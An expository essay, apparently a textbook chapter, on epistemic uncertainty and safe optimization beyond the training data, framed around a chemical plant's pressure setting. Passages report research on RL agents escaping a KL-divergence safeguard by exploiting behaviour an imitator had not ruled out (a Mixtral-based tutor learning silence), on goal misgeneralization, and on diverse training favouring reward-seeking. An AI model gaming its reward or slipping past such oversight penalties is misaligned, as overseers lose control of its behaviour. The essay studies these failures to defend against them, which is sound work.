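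A β this high also brings in rival worlds for harmless events, such as one that might have rewards stop forever once the feed rate reaches a particular untried value. The agent treats these events exactly like dangerous ones. It eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less, but these results hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take. If the plant's operators would never leave 5 bar, such an agent would probably stay there too and miss any gain from a higher pressure.

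An ordinary surrogate lacks this protection because its prior gives such rivals almost no weight. The first engineer in the opening example expected the yield to rise by 2 points per bar, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fall from 80% to zero over one bar would be 164 standard deviations from her estimate. Her prior rules out that fall as firmly as proof would, and no usable β would bring it back into consideration.

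### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who train a language model against a reward model often add another safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which learned to predict what people would write. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*, the average amount of evidence an observer would collect that the actions came from the new policy instead of the old one. Developers hope that if people would never do something terrible, a policy close to an imitation of them won't either.

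*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail when the imitator is Bayesian. For every model of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event E and then predicts actions that maximize the reward. If describing the switch takes Δ bits, the second model's prior probability is at least 2^−Δ times the first's. Observing people's behavior before E cannot change the relative odds of the two models.

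The imitator averages over all its models, so after E it gives the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. An optimizer that switches to that behaviour adds about Δ bits of divergence, and adds them only once. The amount of training data does not appear in the result. More data only make the simplest event that has never happened a little harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

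These rivals are built the same way as the ones that protected the pessimistic agent. That agent considers the worst case, so a rival it cannot rule out makes it more cautious. The same lack of evidence can leave an optimizer that stays close to an average free to act.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in a real imitator, the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the conversation (one nat is about 1.4 bits). With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted silence.

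A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the agent stayed within its limit relative to the imitator but went well over it relative to people. They add that the experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the agent's reward.

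The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the more probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to everything a plant operator has done so far but differ on how the operator will respond to a new alarm. One gives a 90% probability to opening a valve and 10% to closing it, and the other gives the reverse. With equal weights, an ordinary Bayesian imitator gives each action 50%. The pessimistic imitator gives each action 10% and asks for help the remaining 80% of the time.

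If the true model of the operator is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operator would. A policy within a given divergence of this imitator is then at least as close to the operator, and it never takes an action the operator would never take. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the membership cutoff α is below δ times the true model's prior probability. So this guarantee also relies on a prior that gives the true model enough probability.

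Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles as a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend them without a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant hypotheses. An ensemble after long weight decay would not meet this condition.

### How much is a conditional guarantee worth?

People who prove such theorems can fairly reply that every guarantee depends on some assumption, and that a stated one is better than a hidden one. An engineer who reads that a method needs S = 10 can ask whether 10 is reasonable, but to ask the same about an ensemble's random starting weights, she first has to work out what they imply. The assumption can also be very broad. Cohen and Hutter argue that a collection containing every computable world-model is large enough to make their assumption harmless, and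 their theorem covers disasters that a designer could never list.

This is a strong defence of the theorems as mathematics, and of pessimism as a design principle. It is a weaker reason to let an optimizer change the pressure, because a broader assumption permits only smaller changes. In the SafeOpt example, the yield could fall by 8 points before reaching the threshold, so the longest safe step was 8/L bar, or 2 bar with L = 4. A cautious chemist who sets L = 40 to be almost certain that it is large enough can move only 0.2 bar. That may be enough if the plant can measure the result and continue from there. An offline search has no new measurements to correct the assumption, so a very broad limit keeps the optimizer close to 5 bar. A narrower limit lets it move further, but only by relying on a number that the runs never tested.

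Stating an assumption also helps only if somebody can judge it. People can judge a limit in points of yield per bar, but mostly not a limit on a norm. c_E is even harder to judge, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it, so the same event would have a different c_E in a different language.

The bandit and SafeOpt theorems assume that S, L or B is right, so their 95% guarantee accounts only for unlucky noise. An engineer who thinks there is an 80% chance that her limit on the pressure slope holds can claim a probability of only 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, that the bound is valid. The 80% has to come from what she and the chemist know about the reaction.

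## Detecting that a direction never varied

The 400 runs cannot supply that 80%, but they do show that the engineer needs it, because she can work out from them which directions never varied. A constant input is easy to see in its column. To find constant combinations of inputs, she can use the covariance matrix Σ of the recorded inputs. Along a direction v of length one, the inputs have a variance of

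vᵀΣv.

The variance along v is zero exactly when v is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ with eigenvalue zero. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which for Σ equals the variance in that direction.

Suppose temperature has a variance of 100 in the earlier example, where pressure always rose one bar for every ten degrees of heating. Pressure then has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 10. The covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 101 for the joint change that the operators made and an eigenvalue of 0 for the direction (1, −10), which is temperature minus ten times pressure.

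The engineer can now forbid the optimizer to move in such directions. She writes every design as

x = x̄ + Uz,

where x̄ is the average recorded design and the columns of U are the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above zero, and lets the optimizer choose only z. No choice of z can change the pressure if pressure never varied, whatever the surrogate predicts. This *support constraint* would have prevented the failures of the lower confidence bound at the plant, including the false slope from raw pressure readings and the move to 1 bar after long weight decay. It also requires no belief about what pressure does.

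An ensemble does not by itself check whether a direction varied in the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of surrogates for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble's disagreement "contains no explicit comparison with the training inputs".

### Limiting the distance to recorded designs

The constraint does not limit how far the search goes in directions that did vary, and the covariance matrix can miss gaps in the data. For example, if two inputs always lay on a circle, they would vary in every direction, but no recorded design would be near the centre. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded designs detects both problems.

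In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari limit their search to candidates close to the training data. They trained an ensemble on 73,000 simulations of wings in flight. For each candidate, they put 12 features on a common scale and average the distance to the 20 nearest training examples. They reject the candidate if this average exceeds 1.38. In a separate set of simulated examples, 95% were within this limit.

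Their search covered 16,384 wing shapes at three speeds. Of these, 13,418 stayed within the distance limit at every speed, and 2,998 also met all the other requirements. The researchers picked 20 shapes and ran 60 new simulations. All 60 met the requirements, and in 58 the joint 95% intervals contained all 14 quantities that the search relied on. The ensemble's uncalibrated intervals contained all 14 in only 10 simulations.

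The distance limit probably contributed little. Without it, the number of acceptable shapes rises only from 2,998 to 3,077, so the other requirements had already excluded nearly all the distant ones. Nobody simulated the 79 extra shapes, so we can't tell whether the surrogate's predictions for them were wrong. The search also kept every input within its range in the training data, so it had no unvaried direction to move in.

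### Answering only when the data settle the answer

A learner can also refuse to predict. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that receives inputs one at a time, possibly from an adversary. For each input it must either predict the outcome to within ε or answer "I don't know", after which it sees the outcome. One wrong prediction counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner may refuse only a limited number of times.

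In one linear example, a traveller is looking for the cheapest of three routes. Each road has three features, and its cost is w·x, where the true w is (1, 2, 0), unknown to the traveller. A first trip along the middle route shows that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Ordinary regression might settle on w = (1, 1, 1), which fits both observations. It would predict a cost of 14 for the top route and 13 for the middle one, so the traveller would keep taking the middle route and never learn that the top route costs 12.

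The cautious learner instead checks whether a new input is a linear combination of inputs it has already seen. Since (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0), that road's cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 for any w that fits the two observed costs. The input (0, 0, 1) is not a combination of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), so its road could have any cost, and the learner outputs "I don't know". Without noise, each "I don't know" leads to a measurement in a new direction. Inputs with d components have at most d independent directions, so this happens at most d times.

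To include an intercept, the plant engineer adds an input that always equals one. Every run then has the values (1, 5) for the intercept and pressure. Because (1, 8) is not a multiple of (1, 5), the learner makes no prediction at 8 bar. Centring the pressure column or changing its units does not change this result, although both changed the slopes and standard deviations in the earlier examples.

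The learner's certainty still depends on the hypotheses it considers. Suppose the outcome is 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 8. A learner that considers only straight lines can now predict the outcome everywhere, and it predicts 5/3 at x = 1. But if the outcome is the distance from x to some unknown point, that point must be 4, and the correct prediction at x = 1 is 3. Li, Littman and Walsh handle this pair by running a learner for each kind of function and refusing to predict when the two disagree. This works because the true function is one of the two kinds. They leave the case where it is neither as an open problem.

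### Choosing a scale

In real data, pressure readings fluctuate slightly and outcomes are noisy, so an exact check has to be replaced by one with a tolerance. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the movement in each direction by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. Pressure did not vary in these runs, so this means dividing by zero. The table shows how far 8 bar is from the runs under several ways of avoiding the division by zero.

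| Treatment of the constant column | Distance from 5 to 8 bar |
|---|---|
| Divide by zero | infinite |
| Add 0.0001 to the variance | 300 |
| Add 1 to the variance | 3 |
| Leave the column unscaled, in bar | 3 |
| Leave the column unscaled, in pascals | 300,000 |
| Drop directions with no variance | 0 |

Dividing by zero would also make 5.001 bar infinitely far away. The last row describes the pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for a matrix that has no inverse. A detector that uses it ignores pressure. To choose sensibly among these options, the engineer needs a length scale for pressure, as she did with the Gaussian process.

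The wing study also involves a choice of scale, though a less obvious one. Its 12 features are computed from eight settings. Wingspan affects three of the features (span itself, wing area and aspect ratio), while twist affects only one, so a typical change in span counts for more than a typical change in twist.

Some methods derive the tolerance from an explicit assumption. Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the cautious linear learner for noisy outcomes. It treats a direction as poorly measured if the squares of all past movements along it add up to less than 1. It refuses when the new input's component in such directions, v̄, is longer than ε/4, or when too few past inputs resemble the new one in the other directions. The poorly measured directions contribute at most

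2‖v̄‖

to the error, because Strehl and Littman assume that the true slopes, like the estimated ones, form a vector of length at most 1. Two such vectors differ by at most 2.

With ε = 0.1, this learner may predict the effect of a move of 0.025 in a direction that never varied. If the true slope there were 10, that move alone would cause an error of more than 0.2. The limit of 1 plays the same role as S in the bandit theorem.

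Outcomes measured at a range of distances can show how fast errors grow with distance. The wing researchers sorted a calibration set into four groups by distance and found how wide the intervals had to be in each. The required multiple of the ensemble's spread rose from 2.85 in the nearest group to 5.96 in the farthest. On deliberately extreme test examples, using these multiples raised joint coverage from 74% to 91% and made the intervals 55% wider. The engineer has outcomes only at 5 bar, so she cannot do this for pressure.

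### The cost of refusing

Strict refusal becomes impractical when there are many inputs. A learner that answered only for combinations of the 50 MNIST images in the earlier experiment would refuse almost every new digit, yet the MAP network trained on those images classified 66% of new digits correctly.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of refusals. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar owner who wants to predict fights. With 20 regular customers there are about a million possible groups, and without further assumptions the learner may have to refuse once for each. If the owner knows that one customer starts every fight and another always prevents them, the learner needs at most 380 refusals. Like the symmetries and physical laws that linked pressure to other inputs, this assumption is unsafe if it is wrong.

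Even with a strong assumption, a learner may refuse to predict too often. Suppose a reactor has 40 valves, and a batch succeeds only if every valve in some unknown subset is open. A learner that predicts failure whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong can need on the order of a million refusals. Forty-one mistakes may be acceptable if each wastes an hour, but not if one could destroy the reactor.

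A change in a direction that never varied can also be harmless. Suppose the plant's log has a column for the logging software's version, which was always 3. After an upgrade to version 4, a strict check would reject every new design, including exact copies of past runs. The engineer would exempt that column because she knows logging software does not affect chemistry. As with the black pixels in MNIST, that knowledge does not come from the data.

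Li, Lu and colleagues make a similar point about images. A medical classifier should usually handle scans from a new hospital correctly instead of flagging them all, and designers often build networks to ignore such changes. Using the same network's predictions to detect those changes conflicts with that design.

### What common detectors measure

Most detectors for images use a pretrained classifier rather than comparing the images directly. They measure either how far the classifier's internal features for a new image are from those for the training images, or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither measurement shows whether the image came from a different source.

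In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require features that separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. By Mahalanobis distance, a random dog looked more unusual than a random familiar image (one from the trained classes) only 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Detectors based on uncertainty about the label also did poorly in larger tests. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average over 14 large models. Some familiar images also looked unfamiliar by this measure, because they contained several objects and more than one label was correct.

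Another test used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose which feature directions to measure. This improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse on others. A designer therefore cannot know which directions to measure without knowing what kind of change to expect.

In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando draw a different conclusion from the same failures. They want models to estimate how plausible the input itself is, p(x | data), and call the uncertainty about this *domain uncertainty*, a third kind beside epistemic and aleatoric. Multiplying it by the usual prediction gives the joint probability of the input and outcome:

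p(x, y | data) = p(x | data) · p(y | x, data).

Researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on a mixture of 80% similar photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers. They ranked the test images by different measures of uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain first, and measured accuracy on the rest. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty worked worst. Including the true density of the inputs worked best, but a real system would have to estimate that density, which they concede is often too difficult.

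Judging the input's plausibility separately from the prediction makes sense for the plant, because its runs show only that 8 bar is new. But an input's density also depends on the scale used to record it. If recorded feed rates are spread evenly from 1 to 100 litres per minute, every rate has the same density. If the plant records their logarithms instead, a rate of 2 has one fiftieth of the density of a rate of 100, and a detector might flag it. Li, Lu and colleagues also raise this objection. They add that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector, as they found when they fitted Gaussian distributions to image features.

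### Features the network has discarded

A detector that works on learned features cannot detect a change that the features leave out. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, called *feature collapse*, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same features as familiar ones.

Feature collapse can easily happen when an input is constant in training. If pressure was always 5 bar, the weights for the centred pressure column are close to zero after 100,000 steps of weight decay, so the network computes nearly the same features at 8 bar as at 5 bar. A detector that compares those features does not flag the change. Without weight decay, the features do differ, but by an amount that depends on the random initial weights. Checking the network's accuracy on held-out runs does not reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares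 networks with and without it that are equally accurate on test data.

The usual remedy is to require that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

K₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit guarantees that different inputs get different features. A network can meet it by building each layer as f(x) = x + g(x), where g changes by at most c times the change in x. If c is below 1, the distance between two outputs of the layer is at least 1 − c times the distance between its inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) tested this on a two-dimensional problem. A Gaussian process on the features of an ordinary network was confident even far from the data, but with layers restricted in this way, its uncertainty was close to ideal.

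Even with the guarantee, a distance could shrink by a factor of ten billion when c = 0.9 and there are ten layers. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most researchers let c exceed 1 because this works better in practice, but doing so removes the guarantee. The remedy also requires choosing a distance between inputs, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes can be hard when there are many inputs. The table above shows this choice for the pressure column.

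Keeping every feature can also make a network worse at its main task. MNIST digits are grey, so colour never varies in them. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that forcing a network trained on them to represent colour lowered its performance on coloured digits. But detecting a change in colour requires that information. An engineer can avoid this conflict by running the check on the raw columns and letting the surrogate discard features irrelevant to its task.

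### Variables nobody recorded

Even a check on the raw columns covers only recorded inputs. Suppose all 400 runs used catalyst from the same supplier, and the log has no column for supplier. If the plant changes supplier and repeats an old design at 5 bar, every recorded input matches an earlier run. The distance to the nearest run is zero, the support constraint allows the design, and the learner that "knows what it knows" predicts the old yield. An unrecorded change can sometimes be detected through its effects on other inputs, as when lava squares still looked unusual to the robot that had no lava feature. Changing the catalyst has no such effect here, because the operators choose the recorded settings.

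All 150,000 wing simulations used the same wing cross-section, fuselage and tail, and an altitude of 1,200 metres. None of these is among the 12 features, so changing the cross-section would not change a wing's distance score. The 60 new simulations kept the same settings, so they could not have revealed an error caused by changing them. The paper lists the fixed settings, so anyone who wants to build the wing with another cross-section can see that the simulations never covered it. For the plant, the engineer would have to ask the operators what else stayed the same during the 400 runs.

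## Collecting data that vary the direction

The engineer can learn the effect of any variable the operators name only from data in which that variable changes. Young calculates how much an off-support probe, such as a run at 8 bar, is worth compared with another ordinary record.

In the noisy version of the hidden-bit example, where labels at X = 1 match the bit 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. After k probes at X = 1 it is at most

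(2√(ε(1 − ε)))^k,

where ε is the chance that a label fails to match. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.6^k, or about 0.006 nats after ten probes. The bound is loose for small k. A direct calculation gives 0.146 nats after one probe, so one noisy label removes 60% of an uncertainty that a billion ordinary examples would leave alone.

By contrast, if only one training example in a thousand comes from X = 1, the bound given earlier implies that up to a quarter of the uncertainty can remain after about 780 examples. Datasets of that size contain fewer than one example from X = 1 on average, and 46% contain none. Young's upper limit takes about 12,800 examples to fall to 0.006 nats, compared with ten deliberate probes.

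Published chemistry data are also less varied than their volume suggests. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, who collected between 37,000 and 190,000 published reactions for each of four reaction types but could not train a useful predictor for any of the four. The average errors were 15% or more, compared with roughly 5% for models trained on experiments that varied the conditions systematically. For one reaction type, almost 45,000 of the 75,600 records used the same reagent, and reproducing that imbalance in the training data raised the prediction error by about 30%.

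Lack of variety is only part of the explanation. The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* (2024) points out that published records also contain mistakes and report few low yields. But a larger dataset can be less useful than a more varied one. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes a comparison in which models trained on randomly chosen reaction conditions predicted crystal formation better than models trained on a larger set chosen by chemists.

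### What one more observation is worth

Young also derives an exact formula for the value of an observation. Let J be the unknown hypothesis, Y the outcome the engineer wants to predict, and Z the new observation. The mutual information I(J; Z) is the average amount by which seeing Z would reduce uncertainty about J. Given the data so far, the average fall in epistemic uncertainty about Y is

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

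The subtracted term is what Z would still reveal about J to someone who already knew Y. The formula follows from the fact that Y and Z together carry the same information about J in whichever order they arrive:

I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z).

The epistemic uncertainty about Y is I(J; Y) before the observation and I(J; Y | Z) after it, so rearranging gives the result. For one probe in the example above, the difference is 0.368 − 0.146 = 0.222 nats.

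If every hypothesis gives an ordinary example the same probability, then I(J; Z) is zero. Because the subtracted term cannot be negative, the example never lowers the epistemic uncertainty and may raise it. This is why the uncertainty at x = 4 rose with more data in Young's Gaussian-process example. A simpler case has two independent coin flips, J and Y, and a lamp that lights when they differ. Before anyone looks at the lamp, knowing J would not help to predict Y. Once someone has seen the lamp, J determines Y, so all the uncertainty about Y has become epistemic.

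Ordinary data don't help in learning J, but Young's claim that they "strictly hurt" seems too strong. Someone who looks at the lamp is exactly as unsure of Y as before, and on average no observation can increase the total uncertainty about Y. The rise in the epistemic term also requires Z and Y to be related even when J is known. In the Gaussian process they are, because J sets only the amplitude and leaves the rest of the function uncertain. If J stood for the whole function and the noise were independent between measurements, ordinary data could leave the epistemic term unchanged but could not raise it.

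In *active learning*, a program chooses the next examples to label, often those with high epistemic uncertainty. This works well when the available examples cover what the model needs to learn. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested the approach on images whose exact epistemic uncertainty was known. Choosing images by their exact epistemic uncertainty took 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy than choosing them by total uncertainty.

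At the plant, a program that could pick any pressure might well request 8 bar, but one limited to next week's scheduled runs can't, because they are all at 5 bar. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the common advice that when epistemic uncertainty dominates, collecting more labelled samples is more promising than measuring more variables on each sample. That advice fails for pressure if the samples come from the usual schedule. Medical records have the same problem. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as vanishing with infinite data, but also notes that records may contain few invasive tests or PET scans. If doctors never scan a group of patients, more records from those doctors won't show what a scan would reveal.

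A program that is free to choose its observations can still choose badly if it selects them only for information about J. Suppose the engineer is unsure about the effects of both pressure and a new inert gas, and her beliefs about the two are independent. She might learn a lot about J from a run with the new gas at 5 bar. But she would learn just as much from it if she already knew the yield at 8 bar with the old gas, so the two terms in the formula are equal and the run has no value for predicting that yield. Young's rule is to choose the observation with the largest difference between the two terms.

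### A test for whether ordinary data can help

If epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, that is evidence that ordinary data can reduce it. Young tests for such a fall by generating many datasets of two sizes, calculating the average epistemic uncertainty for each size, and checking whether the drop is larger than chance would explain. With two hypotheses, 8,000 datasets of each size and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the drop has to exceed 0.021 nats.

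Finding no drop in uncertainty is only weak evidence that more data won't help. If one example in a thousand comes from X = 1, going from 10 examples to 50 lowers the uncertainty by only about 0.009 nats, which the test would usually miss. The uncertainty can also rise before it falls. For two Gaussian processes with different length scales, Young found that it rose up to about 12 examples and then fell, so comparing 2 examples with 12 would have missed the later drop.

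The test requires a known prior, and an engineer without one might try ensemble disagreement instead. But if she trained her ensemble for more steps on the larger dataset, weight decay could shrink the disagreement about pressure, making it look as if the extra 5-bar runs had helped. Young leaves open whether any weaker test could work without a known prior.

### Varying inputs on purpose

Statisticians have designed experiments to avoid this problem for about a century. In a *factorial experiment*, the experimenter chooses two or more values for each input and runs every combination. Two temperatures and two pressures make four combinations. Temperature and pressure are uncorrelated across these four, so no weighted sum of the two stays constant.

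The formula for the slope in linear regression shows how deliberately varying the pressure would affect the uncertainty of the two engineers in the first example. Suppose the plant adds runs to its original 400, with half of the new runs at 4 bar and half at 6 bar, and the noise is 2 points of yield. The table gives each engineer's standard deviation for the pressure slope, in points per bar.

| Added runs at 4 and 6 bar | First engineer | Second engineer |
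|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Their priors differed by a factor of ten, but after 80 such runs the difference has almost disappeared. Wider pressure changes require fewer runs. If the response is a straight line, 20 runs at 3 and 7 bar would give as much information about the slope as the 80 runs at 4 and 6 bar.

Changing one input at a time is simpler but can miss *interactions*, in which the effect of one input depends on another. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of manure that helps some types of corn more than others. If the plant's operators tried high pressure only at the usual temperature, they would not find out whether it was harmful at other temperatures.

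A full factorial experiment tests every combination of input values, so it soon becomes too large as inputs are added. For ten inputs at two values each, Chemical Processing's *Scientific Method* gives 1,024 runs for the full design, 56 for a reduced design, and 20 for a design that only screens the inputs for their separate effects.

Reduced designs save runs by keeping some combinations constant. Write −1 for the low value of each input and +1 for the high value, and suppose the plant makes only the four runs in which

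pressure = temperature × feed rate.

Each input varies, but pressure minus the product of temperature and feed rate is zero in every run, so the data cannot separate the effect of pressure from an interaction between the other two inputs. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. The designer chose this unvaried direction and can look it up, whereas the plant's happenstance records contain such combinations by accident.

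### Varying the environments of a learned agent

Developers who train agents by trial and error can vary the training environments in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so something other than the rewards determined which one the agent learned.

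Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large. How much a little variation helps seems to depend on which goal the network learns more easily.

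In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that, with ordinary random sampling, about 10% of levels had to separate the two goals in two of their games, and about 1% in a third. They then let an adversary favour levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. This worked in a maze where the cheese was outside its usual corner in only 1% of levels.

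If no such level appears in training, the adversary has nothing to amplify. In that case it succeeded only when the researchers let it edit levels in ways that could move the cheese, so somebody had already made the cheese's position variable. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. Regret can be hard to estimate, too. In a game with keys and chests, the more flexible of the researchers' two adversaries did worse with estimated regret than random sampling did. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a further problem. Once the agent's worst regret can't go any lower, the adversary keeps choosing the levels that produce it, and learning stalls even if the agent could still improve on others.

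Varying the environment can also help a learner infer what somebody else wants. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to infer an expert's reward function from demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In any single environment, some parts of the reward stay unknown however many demonstrations the learner sees, such as the reward for a state that can't be reached there. Their method first cycles through all the available environments, then requests demonstrations in the one where the most remains to be learned about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For environments outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that further demonstrations can't remove. The proof also assumes a known limit on the length of the reward vector, like S in the bandit theorem.

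Adding variety does not distinguish goals that lead to the same behavior in every environment. For example, if the reward is always correct, doing the task as intended looks the same as doing whatever earns reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reward-seeking earns reward in every environment, while narrower habits earn it only in some. This is a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring the training pressures involved.

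### What a small probe misses

Measurements close to 5 bar show how the yield changes there. Suppose the true yield rises by 2 points per bar up to 7 bar, where an unwanted reaction starts, and then falls by 20 points per bar. It is 80% at 5 bar, 84% at 7, 64% at 8 and 24% at 10.

The second engineer makes eight runs at 4 and 6 bar and finds the slope she expected, 2 points per bar. Her standard deviation for the slope falls from 5 to 0.70. The probes were accurate, but they made her search much more dangerous. Before the probes, the search with κ = 2 stopped at 5.04 bar. Now the predicted gain per bar exceeds the penalty of 1.4, so the search goes to 10 bar, where the surrogate predicts a yield of 90% with a lower confidence bound of 83%.

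The problem comes from assuming a straight line. Runs up to 7 bar, however many there are, cannot show whether the line continues or breaks at 7 bar. A Gaussian process would allow for a bend, but fitting it to runs that lie along a straight line between 4 and 6 bar would tend to give a long length scale for pressure, and the surrogate might then be overconfident too.

The engineer could raise the pressure in half-bar steps and measure the yield after each one. At 7.5 bar the yield would be 74%, against a prediction of 85%, and she would know to stop. This works if crossing the threshold only produces a poor batch. If crossing it bursts the reactor, she would find the threshold only by causing the accident. She could instead make the risky runs in a small laboratory reactor, or ask someone who has run such a plant, as the pessimistic agent asks its mentor. Using the laboratory results requires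 assuming that the large reactor behaves like the small one, but data from other reactors could at least have refuted that assumption.

### Choosing which directions to vary

Suppose the operators list 40 conditions that never changed, from the catalyst supplier to the material of the pipes. A screening design with two runs per condition takes 80 runs. If each condition has two possible values, testing every combination would take about 1.1 trillion runs. The screening design can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions change together. For example, a new catalyst may be harmless until the pressure rises.

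The list will also be incomplete, and an unforeseen failure lies in a direction that nobody listed. Experimenters usually randomize the order of their runs so that drift in an unlisted condition, such as the weather, does not line up with changes in a listed one. Randomizing does not protect against an unlisted condition that stays the same throughout. Repeating the experiment at another plant, with another crew and other suppliers, would change many unlisted conditions at once. If the results differed, the engineer would know that at least one of these conditions mattered, but not which.

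An optimizer's own proposals can help narrow the choice, provided someone tests each one before using it. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied a case close to the plant's in *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*. They trained a small language model to write layouts for a 17-by-17 grid of nuclear fuel rods. All 10,000 training layouts had exactly 16 rods containing a neutron absorber, and none came near the target for how strongly the chain reaction should sustain itself. The model mostly reproduced this convention, with 16 absorber rods in 88.6% of its layouts and more than 18 in none.

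The researchers then ran a physics simulation of each new layout the model proposed and trained the model on the results. After 2,000 simulations, the best layouts had 28 to 35 absorbers and met the target. The score never rewarded novelty or a change in the number of absorbers. The table compares the trained model with random layouts, and lower scores are better. An evolutionary search restricted to 16 absorbers scored 12.38.

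| Source of layouts | Share that met the target | Best score, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 0 to 264 absorbers | 0.36% | 1.77 |
| Random, 20 to 40 absorbers | 5.2% | 1.65 |
| Model after feedback | 20.2% | 1.65–1.66 |

Random search over the full range found the useful region in all five runs. When the researchers restricted the search to roughly the right number of absorbers, it matched the model's best designs. Most of the improvement over the 16-absorber designs therefore came from varying the number and testing the results. The learned model mainly produced good layouts more often.

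This approach helps the plant by directing measurements to where the surrogate's errors would affect a decision. If a false slope leads the search to 10 bar, one run there exposes the error, and the engineer does not use runs on directions the optimizer would not explore. But a cautious optimizer that never leaves 5 bar never proposes a test of pressure, so the plant could miss a real gain indefinitely unless someone adds runs at other pressures.

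The proposals also depend on the score. When Lee and colleagues removed the chain-reaction target from it, four of five training runs ended up proposing layouts with no absorbers. The model could also change only what its designers allowed. It could choose fuel or absorber at 264 positions, but the other 25 positions and the rod materials were fixed. Similarly, the plant's optimizer cannot propose a new catalyst supplier.
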